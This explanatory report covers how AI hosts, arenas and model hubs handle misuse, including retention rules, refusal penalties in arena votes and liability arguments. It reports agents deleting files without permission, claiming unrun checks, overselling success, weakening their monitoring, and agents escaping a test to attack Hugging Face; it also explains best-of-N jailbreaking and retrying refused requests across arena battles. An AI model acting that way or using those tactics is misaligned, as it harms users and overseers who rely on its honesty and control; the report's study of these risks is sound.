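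Nvidia and Microsoft helped develop the list of risks behind the index, and Hugging Face was among its supporters. All three distribute models, so they have an interest in what the index counts as harmful. The index uses four public tests, which limits how far any of the three companies could skew the scores.

For *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the cloud company Ubicloud paid the security firm Superagent to examine the three open-weight models, then published the study itself. Vendor-funded studies deserve some suspicion, but a host that pays for one knows more about what it is selling than a host that relies on the developer's word.

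### OctoML and Civitai

In late 2023, a host's filter changed what users of the model hub Civitai could make almost overnight. Civitai let visitors generate images on its site, but it passed their prompts to OctoML, a start-up that produced the images on Amazon's servers.

In leaked Slack messages, people at OctoML worried that some of the images they were producing "could be categorized as child pornography", according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. On 5 December, 404 Media published an investigation based on the leak. Its reporters had also seen prompts asking for sexual images of real people.

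Civitai responded the same day by blocking prompts that combined certain celebrities' names with sexual terms. It also made a small add-on file that steers the model away from drawing children, and applied it automatically whenever a prompt had a mature theme. By that evening Civitai had applied the file to more than 1.4 million images, which gives some idea of how much mature material OctoML was producing. 404 Media could still generate sexual images of famous women who weren't on the celebrity filter's list.

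OctoML then put its own filter on everything it generated for Civitai. The filter was much broader and blocked a plain request for a nude with no real person in it. A Civitai community manager warned users that it would probably block safe pictures too. Shortly afterwards, OctoML ended the contract, citing its commitment to "the safe and responsible use of AI".

OctoML could have installed such a filter at any time, since every prompt passed through its systems. It did so only after the story came out, although its staff had already described the problem in written messages. An American court might now ask whether those messages show the actual knowledge that an aiding and abetting claim requires.

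The episode also shows that one host can achieve little alone. Civitai told its users to complain to OctoML and advertised for a provider that "believes in the open source way". By Saturday morning it had found a possible replacement and told users that sexual images might be back the next day.

### Customers who want nothing stored

OctoML could read what Civitai's users typed. Many business customers now pay to prevent anyone at the host from reading their requests. A hospital or bank may be legally barred from leaving patients' or clients' details on another company's computers. The usual solution is "zero data retention", under which the host deletes each request after answering it.

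In June 2026 this conflicted with Anthropic's safety rules. The company had decided to keep prompts and answers for 30 days for its most capable group of models, which includes Claude Fable 5, on every platform that sells them. At launch, Bedrock customers who wanted Fable 5 had to agree to let Anthropic hold their data and possibly have people read it. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that one German user called the rule a deal breaker and another commenter asked how a firm with health data could lawfully comply.

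Chris Farris, a researcher at the security firm Securosis, argued that Bedrock's whole value had been its neutrality between customers and model developers. "The broker is now a passthrough," Securosis wrote. He also objected that AWS had switched on the sharing option without warning security teams, and had buried in its documentation the setting that blocks it.

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from Bedrock three days after launch because of an unrelated US export control order. The model later returned on different terms. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS now stores prompts and answers internally for up to 30 days, its own staff do any reviewing, and Anthropic receives nothing. Customers whose accounts forbid storage get an error when they try to use Fable 5. AWS still keeps no prompts or answers from older models such as Claude Opus 4.8, whatever the customer's settings.

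The new arrangement answers the complaint about neutrality, but it leaves AWS to find any misuse without Anthropic's help.

#### What a host can only see by looking back

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* argues for storage on the grounds that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In "best-of-N jailbreaking", an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. If a filter stopped each variation 99% of the time, and the attempts were independent, an attacker who automated 300 of them would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one through.

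Extortion and espionage campaigns are even harder to detect, because each step can look like ordinary programming. A request to sort a list of files by size looks harmless unless the host also sees that the previous request copied those files from someone else's network.

A host that keeps no text can still detect a fair amount of misuse. Filters check each request while it is in memory, so they need no archive. The host can also count each account's blocked requests without keeping the requests themselves. Three hundred blocked attempts in ten minutes would stand out, but the espionage campaign would go unnoticed because nothing in it would trip a filter.

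Microsoft already works partly this way. Customers who meet its conditions can apply to have storage and human review switched off. Software may still check their prompts as they arrive, and Microsoft can still restrict a customer's access if it detects severe or repeated abuse. It may then ask the customer to turn human review back on. Microsoft concedes that detection "may be less accurate" without human reviewers. Nobody can read the conversation and correct the software if, for example, it mistakes a crime novelist's prompts for abuse.

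Storing requests helps victims less than it helps security teams. If a host deletes requests after 30 days, a woman who finds a fake nude of herself six weeks after it was made is too late for the record to help her, unless the host's software flagged the request at the time.

Hosts also make exceptions to their usual rules on retaining and reviewing data. Anthropic lets some large customers use its newest models with no retention under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. AWS's terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, let the company review a flagged request or answer if it detects apparent CSAM.

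Safety testers, among others, have good reason to want nothing stored, because a developer that could read an evaluator's questions could train its next model to pass. An assessment by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit, includes a commitment that companies will not store or analyse outside evaluators' test runs without permission, and quotes Anthropic as saying it gives evaluators access with zero retention. But a host's software can't distinguish a tester who sends a thousand dangerous questions from an attacker, so the host has to know who the tester is before it agrees not to monitor the tester's queries.

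### Stolen and resold access

Checking an account key only helps if the person using the key is the customer. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. It attributed the falling cost of these attacks largely to freely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). An API is the interface through which one program sends requests to another. The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new.

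A reseller might forward other people's requests through API keys stolen from a company or accounts opened with false details, so the host sees only one paying customer. If the host notices abuse and closes the account, the reseller's customers lose access for a few hours while the reseller switches to another account. Legitimate apps and routers also send many users' requests through a single account, so heavy and varied traffic doesn't prove abuse.

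Anthropic's terms on AWS forbid resale without its approval and require customers to report a compromised account promptly. An honest company will report a compromise once it knows, but it may not find out until the bill arrives. If it has chosen zero retention, the company and the host may both be unable to reconstruct the thief's requests.

The NCSC's warning is good evidence that resale is common enough to worry a government agency, but it doesn't show how much of the rise came from resold access and how much from open models, which need no account. The difference affects what a host should do, because stricter customer checks would hurt resellers but wouldn't affect an attacker who runs an open model on his own machine.

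#### Should hosts verify who their customers are?

Under "Know Your Customer" rules, banks must identify their customers before opening an account. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), a set of policy proposals published in December, asks governments to extend this idea to AI. Companies would identify anyone who obtains the computing power needed to train the most advanced models or special access to dangerous capabilities. They would also find out who ultimately controls that access, and watch for signs of stolen access, evasion of the checks or serious misuse.

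Monitoring is the most useful of these measures against resale. An identity check at sign-up catches a reseller who invents a company, but not one who steals a key from a real company that passed the check. To catch the second reseller, the host has to notice unusual requests, such as an accountancy firm asking about flaws in hospital software at three in the morning. It can do so only if it monitors the content of requests, at least while they are in memory. Since the host doesn't have to store requests to monitor them, it can combine strict identity checks with zero retention, but the checks would be fairly weak without monitoring.

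Microsoft also wants countries to agree on a common minimum, so that abusers can't sign up wherever the checks are loosest. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring, and that Anthropic's misuse reports probably understate what the best attackers do.

Microsoft has an interest here too, because it already verifies large business customers and could absorb the cost of new rules more easily than a small host could. But its proposal covers only high-risk access, so a student who wants a chatbot to check her French wouldn't have to submit her passport. It would probably also miss the photo-editing app, because an ordinary image model doesn't involve frontier-scale computing or a specially restricted capability. A host could sell fake nude pictures of somebody's colleague without having to check who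 was buying them.

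## What arena logs and votes show about open evaluation and misuse

Arenas keep records that many inference hosts delete, because prompts, answers and votes are what they have to sell. They publish some of these records, so outsiders know more about what people type into arenas than about how people use most commercial services. The records also show how visitors vote when a model refuses a request, which gives developers who want a high ranking a reason to care about refusals.

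### How votes become a ranking

Visitors in battle mode can vote for either answer or call a tie. Arena counts a vote towards its public ranking only if the visitor cast it before seeing the models' names. After a vote, it draws two new models, even if the visitor stays in the same chat. If visitors choose the models themselves, Arena collects the prompts for research but leaves any votes out of the ranking.

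Arena calculates the ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for rating competitors who meet in pairs. Each AI model gets one number, and the gap between two numbers determines how often the higher-rated one should win. If a and b are the ratings of models A and B, then on the scale used in chess:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

Software calculates the ratings that best fit all the votes. Two models with equal ratings should each win half of their battles against each other, and a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64%. Arena also adjusts for style, so a model gains less from long or heavily formatted answers.

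### A million conversations from 2023

In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) published a million conversations with 25 models, collected on the arena's website between April and August 2023. The conversations came from about 210,000 IP addresses, and the site was free to use without registering. Those models are long obsolete, but the dataset is still one of the largest public records of what people ask when a site lets them ask almost anything.

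OpenAI's moderation tool flagged at least one message in 54,427 of the conversations, or about 5%. Sexual content accounted for 33,968 of these, far more than any other category. The true share of harmful conversations was probably higher, since the researchers found many harmful messages that the tool missed.

The 5% doesn't measure how many people had bad intentions, because someone who types a forbidden request to see which model refuses it leaves the same record as someone who wants the answer. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), which analysed the 777,453 English conversations, describes them as evaluation sessions that "front-load adversarial and explicit prompts". The log also doesn't show what anyone did with an answer.

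The log does show large differences between models. The tool flagged visitors' messages in 7,083 conversations with Vicuna-33B, an open model without safety training, and the model's answers in 6,721. For Llama-2-13B-chat, which had safety training, the figures were 831 and 53. Visitors also sent flagged messages in 23% of conversations with Vicuna-33B but only 3% of those with the smaller Vicuna-13B, the site's default. People may have sought out the larger model for sexual writing, although a few persistent visitors or automated scripts could have produced the same pattern.

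#### Publishing the unsafe conversations

Zheng and his co-authors tried to remove conversations that contained personal information, but kept unsafe conversations so that researchers could study them. Visitors had consented to publication by accepting the site's terms of use.

The decision soon helped safety research. The researchers fine-tuned a small open model on the flagged messages, and on a test of 110 difficult messages it classified harmful content about as well as GPT-4. They also built a safety test from 50 of the log's "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's safeguards. But the public file therefore contained prompts that had worked on GPT-4 and Claude. Those models' developers could change their services in response, but developers of open-weight models couldn't patch copies that people had already downloaded.

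WildChat, another large log of chatbot conversations, was released more cautiously. According to Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, its public version leaves out flagged content, and researchers can get the full version through an access gate. Publishing everything was reasonable in 2023, when most of the flagged material was sexual text. That would be much harder to defend if the log showed people using a model like GLM-5.3 to write working attacks on browsers.

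### How voters treat refusals

*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) studied how a refusal affects a model's chances of winning. Pasch started with 57,477 Chatbot Arena battles and kept the 49,938 in which the visitor had sent only one prompt. He labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a classifier, which matched his labels on 88% of the answers not used in training.

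Pasch separated ethical refusals, such as declining to explain how to hack a computer, from technical ones, such as being unable to look up today's gold price. He also separated refusals from disclaimers, where the model expresses a concern but still attempts the task. The last column below comes from his follow-up, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), in which GPT-4o judged the same battles.

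| Type of answer | Share of answers | Voters: win | Voters: loss | Voters: tie | GPT-4o as judge: win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% | 46% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 46% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% | 43% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 27% |

Ethical refusals won only 8% of their battles, and as few as 4% when the other model gave a normal answer. They also tied more often than any other type of answer, presumably because voters had little reason to prefer either model when both refused.

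More surprisingly, answers that included an ethical disclaimer but still complied won slightly more often than normal ones. One model, for example, wrote that it did not encourage gambling and then gave the visitor the betting formula they had asked for. Voters evidently don't mind a warning as long as they also get what they asked for, so a developer who wants votes has an incentive to replace refusals with warnings.

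#### How much of the penalty is deserved?

Voters penalized refusals less when the prompt was clearly sensitive, or when the refusal was detailed and addressed the question. So part of the penalty falls on models that refuse harmless requests or give stock replies, and those models deserve to lose. But a vote records only the visitor's preference. A man who wants help stalking his ex-wife will vote against the model that refuses, and his vote counts as much as anyone else's.

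The comparison also mixes the effect of refusing with other differences. Prompts that provoke refusals differ from other prompts, and models that refuse often might be worse in other ways. In a follow-up, Pasch adjusted for the length of both answers and their similarity to the prompt, and found that an ethical refusal lowers the chance of winning by 32 percentage points, but did not adjust for which model was answering.

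Kireyev used the partial randomness of chatbot replies to isolate how a refusal affects whether the user sends another message. The same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one, so he compared such cases in one-to-one chats from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and log with enough data, a refusal made the user less likely to continue, by between 3 and 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

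Refusals therefore do drive some users away, though less consistently than Pasch's figures might suggest. Losing these users isn't always bad for safety. A user who stops after a refusal may be a frustrated nurse with a question about drug doses, or a would-be poisoner who has given up. A company can't tell them apart from the logs, and if it tracks only user retention, it will count both as losses.

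*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found in an experiment that participants were more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals, which suggests that people dislike refusals even when the alternative is worse. When refusals were infrequent, explaining them raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, but these participants were still slightly less satisfied overall than those who saw no refusals.

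An arena could reduce the penalty for ethical refusals by letting AI models judge the battles. After the same adjustments, the penalty was 12 percentage points with GPT-4o as the judge and 23 with Llama 3 70B, compared with 32 with human voters. But Arena reported in September 2026 that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans prefer those responses.

### What refusing costs in rating points

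Suppose a model wins half its battles when it answers every prompt. Its developer then trains it to refuse the most harmful 5% of prompts, and it wins only 10% of the battles on those prompts. Its overall win rate becomes 0.95 × 50% + 0.05 × 10%, or 48%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, its rating falls by about 14 points against the same opponents.

Pasch's figures give a somewhat smaller penalty for refusing. If a tie counts as half a win, a normal answer scores 51.5% and an ethical refusal 28.5%. A model that refuses 5% of prompts on ethical grounds then averages 50.35%, which lowers its rating by about 8 points compared with never refusing. Leaving ties out raises the penalty to about 12 points. With ties counted as half a win, the penalty is only about 4 points at the 2.7% rate of ethical refusals in his data.

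No visitor would notice a difference of 8 or 14 points, but it could easily separate adjacent models in the ranking. How much a developer loses by refusing also depends on its rivals. A developer that is more careful than the others loses points alone, whereas if every developer refused the same prompts, those battles would mostly end in ties and nobody's rating would fall.

Arena could fix much of this with the method it already uses to control for style. It could add a term for refusals to the Bradley–Terry model and estimate which model would win if neither had refused. The adjustment would have to cover only prompts that a separate check had found harmful, because otherwise a model that refused to summarise the *Iliad* would not be penalised. Arena already corrects for factual errors that voters miss, with a leaderboard launched in July 2026 that combines human preference with factual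 accuracy.

### Filtering prompts changes the test

Filtering harmful prompts before they reached the models would protect people, but it would also change what the ranking measures. If a filter removed exactly the 5% of prompts that the careful model refuses, the model would regain its 14 points without changing. The ranking would then no longer measure how models handle dangerous requests. Real filters also block legitimate questions about medicine, security and sex, and a model that is unusually good at answering them would lose its advantage.

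Without a filter, an arena gives anyone free access to strong models, and the battle format makes it easier to keep trying a request until a model answers. If every model refused a particular request 70% of the time, independently of the others, a person asking one model would get an answer 30% of the time. A battle puts the request to two models, which raises the chance to 51%. Because Arena draws a new pair after each vote, three battles would raise it to 88%. Real models tend to refuse the same things, so the true figures would be lower, but the person would still have a better chance than with a single chatbot.

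How much this matters depends on which models the arena offers. Somebody who wants pornographic text can already download an uncensored model, so an arena adds little. It adds more when it offers a closed model whose developer normally charges for access or limits it, or a model that hasn't been released.

Arena's FAQ does not describe any filter on prompts or answers, and its terms allow screening but do not require it. In 2023 many flagged prompts reached the models, because the published log contains the answers. If Arena filters now, it could show this by publishing the share of prompts it blocks and their categories.

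The platform could also avoid the worst of the trade-off by treating flagged prompts separately. It could send them only to released models, keep the resulting votes out of the main ranking, and publish how often each model refused. If about 5% of conversations are still flagged, the main ranking would lose very little data.

### Models that nobody has released

LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, which Arena has since replaced with a newer version, describes how codenamed models are tested. Arena adds the model under an anonymous label and keeps it in battles until its rating settles or the developer withdraws it. Arena then gives the developer the rating and a sample of up to 20% of the votes, and removes the model. Developers may test several variants of the same model.

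None of these steps is a safety check. The policy's security section covers attacks on the website and fake votes, not dangerous answers. According to Arena's current FAQ, a codenamed model must meet the developer's release criteria and Arena's own requirements before its score appears on the public leaderboard, but the public has already used the model by then. Developers may well test their models for safety before handing them over, but neither document requires them to show Arena any results.

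Arena could reasonably ask for this. LMArena's *Fueling the World's Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform* reports more than 400 new model evaluations in the months after the company's May 2025 seed round. Running a standard set of harmful requests on 400 models is manageable, unlike testing the three million on Hugging Face, and Arena could test each model in an afternoon before its first battle.

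Codenames also make problems harder to trace. Under the older policy, when Arena published conversations with a model that had never appeared on the leaderboard, it labelled the model "anonymous". A researcher who found a dangerous answer in the data would not know which developer to warn, and would have to rely on Arena, which would know, to pass the warning on.

Pre-release testing makes the incentive against refusals more direct. A developer might enter two variants that differ only in that one refuses 5% of prompts, see the one that refuses score about 10 points lower, and release the other, even though no one at the company decided to weaken the model's safeguards. The developer also receives its own model's conversations, so its staff can read the refusals that lost votes.

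Developers can also train models directly on votes. In October 2026, Arena described using 5 million votes and a set of written criteria to improve image models. The training raised FLUX.2 dev to second place in the text-to-image ranking. If people who vote on images dislike refusals as much as people who vote on text do, training on votes alone would teach a model to refuse less. Written criteria could counteract this if they include one for safety.

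### RedTeam Arena

In 2024 LMSYS, the research group behind Chatbot Arena, made *RedTeam Arena*, a game in which thousands of players tried to get around a model's safeguards by persuading it to say a particular "bad word". LMSYS built the game with a community of people who do this as a hobby.

LMSYS treated each round as a contest between the player and a combination of model and target word. If p is the player's skill, m the model's resistance and w the difficulty of the word, then:

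P(player wins) = e^p / (e^p + e^(m + w))

This is the same kind of formula as Bradley–Terry, but it splits the opponent's strength into a score for the model and a score for the word. For 20 models and 100 words, LMSYS had to estimate 120 scores instead of one for each of the 2,000 combinations. The split also prevents a weak model from looking strong because it happened to be assigned difficult words.

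Everyone in the game was there to attack the models, so its records don't mix testers with abusers as ordinary arena logs do. LMSYS also planned to delay publishing the data to give developers time to respond, a more careful approach than Zheng and colleagues took with the jailbreaks in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

A model that can be persuaded to swear won't necessarily explain how to make a nerve agent, and LMSYS did not present the results as a safety ranking. It wrote that easily persuaded models "are not worse", only more controllable, and that this could be good or bad depending on the use. A novelist, for example, may want a model that is easy to persuade.

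### The Alignment Index

On 8 October 2026 Arena introduced its Alignment Index, which it describes as a measure of how well models act in line with human intent. The index compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions in which they worked as agents, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers, and newer generations did better than older ones. Even the best models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they had not run.

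The sessions came from real users, which is a considerable strength. Models sometimes behave better when they recognise a test, and a user's request to repair a spreadsheet is unlikely to look like one.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports a similar exercise on 8,600 real transcripts of coding agents. In the public portion, 1.8% of sessions contained a severe case of an agent overselling its success, and 1.9% contained a severe case of an agent weakening its monitoring without permission. The post warns against using these figures to compare models, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of tasks, and a model that people trust with difficult tasks has more opportunities to fail.

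Arena can avoid that problem by assigning models to sessions at random, as it does for Agent Arena, its general ranking of agents. Each model then gets equally difficult work on average, and Arena compares the outcomes. If the Alignment Index uses the same assignment, its comparison of the 27 models is more reliable than one based on whatever transcripts were available.

Arena's index is much less informative about misuse. If a user tells an agent to copy a colleague's private photographs from a shared drive, and the agent does so and honestly reports it, the agent has acted in line with its user's intent, though the colleague would not call it aligned. The Artificial Analysis Safety Index comes closer to measuring this kind of misuse because it tests whether models refuse harmful requests. A developer could therefore do well on Arena's index and badly on the Safety Index.

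The general agent ranking may also penalize refusals. When the ranking launched in June 2026, Arena scored agents on five signals, including whether the user marked the task a success, whether praise outnumbered complaints, and whether the agent carried out corrections to the user's satisfaction. An agent that rightly refused to copy the photographs would probably do badly on all three. Arena revised its signals in November, and it could check for this penalty by comparing the scores for refusals of harmful tasks with those for refusals of harmless ones.

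### When arena models can act

In one week around that launch, visitors gave Arena's agents 160,480 tasks. Agents used at least one tool in three-quarters of the sessions and ran commands on a computer in 41%. They issued about 936,000 commands and wrote some 40 million lines of code. By 22 November, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) had drawn on more than a million sessions.

An ordinary battle produces text, which can hurt a third person only if someone acts on it. An agent can do the harm itself, for instance by trying passwords on a stranger's website. Arena would then have supplied the computer used to do the harm as well as the conversation, and its claim to be a place to compare other companies' "raw output" would be much less convincing.

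Users are also more exposed since October 2026, when Arena began letting them connect Gmail, Google Drive, their calendars and other accounts to its agents. A model that deletes files without permission does far more harm in a family's photo archive than in a practice folder. If Arena picks the model at random, as its ranking method requires, users may also be giving a model they would never have chosen access to their email.

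Because Arena shares conversations, its FAQ recommends keeping sensitive information out of them. Users can't follow that advice after connecting a mailbox, and the people who wrote the emails haven't agreed to Arena's terms. Arena should probably exclude connected sessions from everything it shares unless the user specifically agrees.

To rank agents, Arena has to record each session from the first instruction to the last command. These records give it an advantage over a host that stores nothing, because it can spot an attack whose individual steps look harmless. Arena already searches them for praise, complaints and calls to tools that don't exist. Searching them for signs of an intrusion would take more work but wouldn't require new access to anyone's data.

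Arena found that its agents sometimes push back against a user, but they "usually only sound firm" and give way under further pressure. This finding is about disagreements in general, not harmful requests. If agents also give way on harmful requests, counting their first refusals would make them look safer than they are.

### Who pays for the ranking

In September 2025 Arena began selling businesses, model labs and developers detailed reports, called AI Evaluations, on how a model performs with Arena's visitors. By June 2026 the service was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, more than three times the December rate (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*). Arena announced the Alignment Index together with a $200 million investment that valued the company at $3.1 billion.

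Arena has a conflict of interest because it takes money from companies that it ranks, as credit-rating agencies do from companies whose debt they rate. This doesn't show that Arena has favoured a customer, and cheating on the main ranking would be fairly risky. The older policy promised to publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025, and in December 2025 Arena released the software that turns votes into ratings. Anyone can recalculate the published ranking and would notice if a customer's model had gained 30 points that the votes didn't support.

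Outsiders would find it much harder to check the Alignment Index, because the sessions behind it contain people's files and instructions, which Arena can't simply publish. Arena could let independent researchers inspect a sample under a confidentiality agreement. It could also disclose which of the 27 models' developers are its customers.

Arena's pricing also creates a conflict of interest over safety. According to Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, an investor research report, labs pay for evaluations by the volume of battles. A blocked prompt can't become a battle, so strict filtering could cost Arena money. If filtering would block only about 5% of prompts, the loss would be small, and a scandal could easily cost more.

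Under its older policy, Arena reported the results of pre-release tests privately to the developer and then removed the model. If a test showed that a customer's new agent readily broke into other people's accounts, the policy did not require Arena to tell anyone else.

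## Arguments about how much a platform should owe

An arena that tells only its paying customer about a dangerous test result may be acting legally. Whether it should tell anyone else depends on what platforms owe to people who never agreed to their terms. Some writers base the duty on a platform's power to prevent harm, and others on its knowledge of the harm or how much its service contributes to it. Hugging Face's chief executive thinks existing law is mostly enough, and many researchers worry more about protecting people who test models.

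### Whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply

Economists who study accidents argue that whoever pays for a harm has a reason to prevent it, and that some parties can prevent it much more cheaply than others. They conclude that the law should make the "cheapest cost avoider" pay.

Bao Kham Chau and George He apply this argument to generative AI in a paper summarised in Berkman Klein Center's *Audio deepfakes and the regulation of the landlords of creativity* (2025). Their "landlords" are the companies that have the resources to build large models and mostly rent out access to them. Chau and He would hold these companies liable by default for most misuse. A landlord could reduce its liability by giving unidentified users only heavily tested features and keeping records that link each registered user's requests to the results.

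The comparison fits an inference host fairly well, since it owns the machines and charges for their use, though it didn't train the model. It fits a hub's downloads badly, because a hub can't take back a file it has given away. The record-keeping condition would also cause trouble for hosts that promise customers they won't store anything.

Gorwa and Veale see hubs as a "regulatory access point", where one decision can affect everyone who gets a model there. They don't think hubs should examine every model for every possible harm. They suggest measures that take less work, such as searching model descriptions for keywords, employing staff to look for problem models, and turning off one-click deployment for a model until somebody has reviewed it.

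The Brussels think tank CEPS makes a similar case in *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), which proposes obligations for GitHub and Hugging Face as the "chokepoint". CEPS points out that Italy banned the Chinese developer DeepSeek's app within 72 hours, but people could still download the weights from Hugging Face. CEPS doesn't specify what the obligations should be, and it concedes that model files spread through mirrors and torrents, so restricting the two platforms would leave other routes open.

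*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that when several parties could each reduce a harm, making only one of them pay for it will lead the others to spend too little on prevention.

Suppose a hobbyist's demo on a hub causes $90,000 of harm a year. The hobbyist could prevent half of that with a $500 filter, and the hub could prevent two-thirds of the remainder with $3,000 of regular testing. Together, these measures would cut the harm to $15,000, which is well worth their cost. But if only one party is liable, the other gains nothing by paying for its own measure. If the law had to choose one of them, the hub would be the better choice because it could require the filter in its terms, whereas the hobbyist couldn't require the hub to do anything and probably couldn't pay $90,000.

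#### The cost of blocking too much

The best argument against holding platforms liable for misuse is that nobody can foresee every use of a general-purpose tool, and that a company facing liability will block too much. Like image editors, video recorders have substantial lawful uses, and for that reason the US Supreme Court refused in the Betamax case of 1984 to hold Sony liable for people who copied television programmes with its recorders.

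The share of a filter's blocks that fall on legitimate requests depends on how common abuse is. A filter might catch 95% of abusive requests and wrongly block 1% of legitimate ones. If 1% of a million requests are abusive, it stops 9,500 abusive requests and blocks 9,900 legitimate ones, so slightly more than half of its blocks are mistakes. If 20% are abusive, it stops 190,000 abusive requests and blocks 8,000 legitimate ones, so only about 4% of its blocks are mistakes.

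AI Forensics' decoy demos suggest that the abusive share of free image editor use could be nearer 20% than 1%, though the owners of popular demos could measure it much better. Even if the share is 1%, someone who can't edit a holiday photo loses much less than someone depicted in a fake nude.

Wrongly refusing legitimate requests still matters, because a company that is penalized for abuse but not for wrongful refusals has an incentive to set its filter too strictly.

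The argument that misuse is hard to foresee is much stronger for a stored file than for a demo that digitally undresses people on a plain request. Once an auditor has shown a hub what the demo does, its misuse is no longer hard to foresee.

### Acting on notice

A platform's duty could instead depend on what it knows. It would not have to search for problems, but it would have to act promptly once somebody told it about a specific one. The Digital Services Act's safe harbour works this way, though EU legislators carried the rule over from an older e-commerce law and didn't design it for AI models. The argument for applying it to models is that a duty to search everything would be expensive and would encourage needless removals, while victims and researchers can supply facts that a platform can't learn from a model's file.

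Because checking a complaint about a model may take technical work, Gorwa and Veale propose standard "evidence packs", so that complainants would know what a hub needs to act. A pack for an image editor might contain a volunteer's photograph, the exact request, the result and the date, which a moderator could use to repeat the test in a few minutes.

The main weakness of the rule is that victims must first identify the model that harmed them. A fake nude usually doesn't show which tool made it. A student may know which classmate shared the picture but not whether he used a demo, a paid app or his own computer. The rule also favours platforms that avoid looking for problems, since they learn of fewer and so have to do less.

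Even a good notice may lead to the removal of only one copy. In 2019, after users complained, GitHub removed copies of a program that undressed women in photographs, but Gorwa and Veale found several copies still on the site in late 2023. After a valid notice, a hub could reduce this problem without searching everything by looking for identical files and checking the uploader's other models.

### Neutral infrastructure

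Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argued in September 2026 that existing cyber laws are probably sufficient to govern AI, as Bolt (2026) reported in *Even After an AI Cyberattack*. The argument for treating platforms as neutral infrastructure runs roughly as follows:

1. The law already punishes people who use AI to commit crimes.
2. Defenders need the same tools as attackers.
3. Restrictions on the tools hurt defenders, while determined attackers get around them.
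4. Governments should therefore pursue the people who misuse models and leave the infrastructure alone.

In July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, carrying out about 17,600 actions against Hugging Face's systems. Delangue told the UN Security Council on 23 September that his team had tried to use closed models in its response, but their safeguards couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. The team instead used Nvidia's version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, according to The Next Web's *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders* (2026).

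He does support some new rules. He asked the Council for stronger standards on incident disclosure, including mandatory sharing of complete records of what the agents did. In August he had called for mandatory public reporting of attacks by AI agents, but had not backed a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security slow or shut down a model that escaped control, according to The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks*.

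Delangue's argument was about cyberattacks, and it is much weaker for sexual images. A security team may need a model that can write attacks in order to understand them, but making fake nudes doesn't help a woman defend herself against them.

Companies have also lobbied for open models more broadly. In July 2026 more than 200 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, signed the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Nvidia sells the chips that run these models, publishes models of its own and agreed two months later to buy Hugging Face. Businesses that develop open models or build products on them also stand to gain from lighter rules, as does Delangue, whose company distributes them. These interests are a reason to look for support from people who don't stand to gain, though they don't make the argument wrong.

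#### Platforms that choose and promote

Critics reply that a platform which ranks, promotes or runs models isn't passive. Hugging Face puts some demos at the top of its list and lends them processors. Delangue told TIME in an earlier interview that the company can enforce community standards that stop harmful models from spreading. If so, it is fair to ask how well it enforces them.

Civitai has been less neutral. It ran a "bounty" system that let users offer rewards for models of particular real people. Gorwa and Veale report that when an artist complained about a model that imitated his style, Civitai's staff emailed him to announce a contest for the best imitation, with one of his own prints as first prize.

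Existing law also varies by place. In the EU it has included a ban on nudification systems since 2 December, so a hub that promises only to obey the law commits to more there than in most of the United States. Europeans are still arguing about whether their law compensates victims adequately. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discuss the renewed calls for liability rules that followed the withdrawal of a proposed AI Liability Directive.

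### What the platform adds

Another approach is to ask how much harm would happen without the platform. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues popularised this test for open-weight models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An assessor identifies a specific threat, then works out how serious it already was and how well existing defences coped. The assessor then looks for evidence that the open model increases the threat, considers how easily society could defend against the extra risk, and states the remaining uncertainty.

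Applied to a platform's decision about one model, the test is a subtraction:

marginal risk = expected harm if the platform offers the model − expected harm if it doesn't

The argument is that a platform can be responsible only for harm it could have prevented. This excludes harm that would have happened anyway, so the platform's duties should match the remaining harm.

How much a hub contributes to harm can differ greatly between a file and a demo of the same model. Suppose 100 people are using a one-click demo to make fake nudes, and the hub switches it off. If 25 find another demo, five install the model at home and 70 give up, then most of the harm depended on the demo. Now suppose 100 people who already run models at home want the file. If the hub deletes it and 90 find a copy elsewhere, the hub's copy made a difference to only ten.

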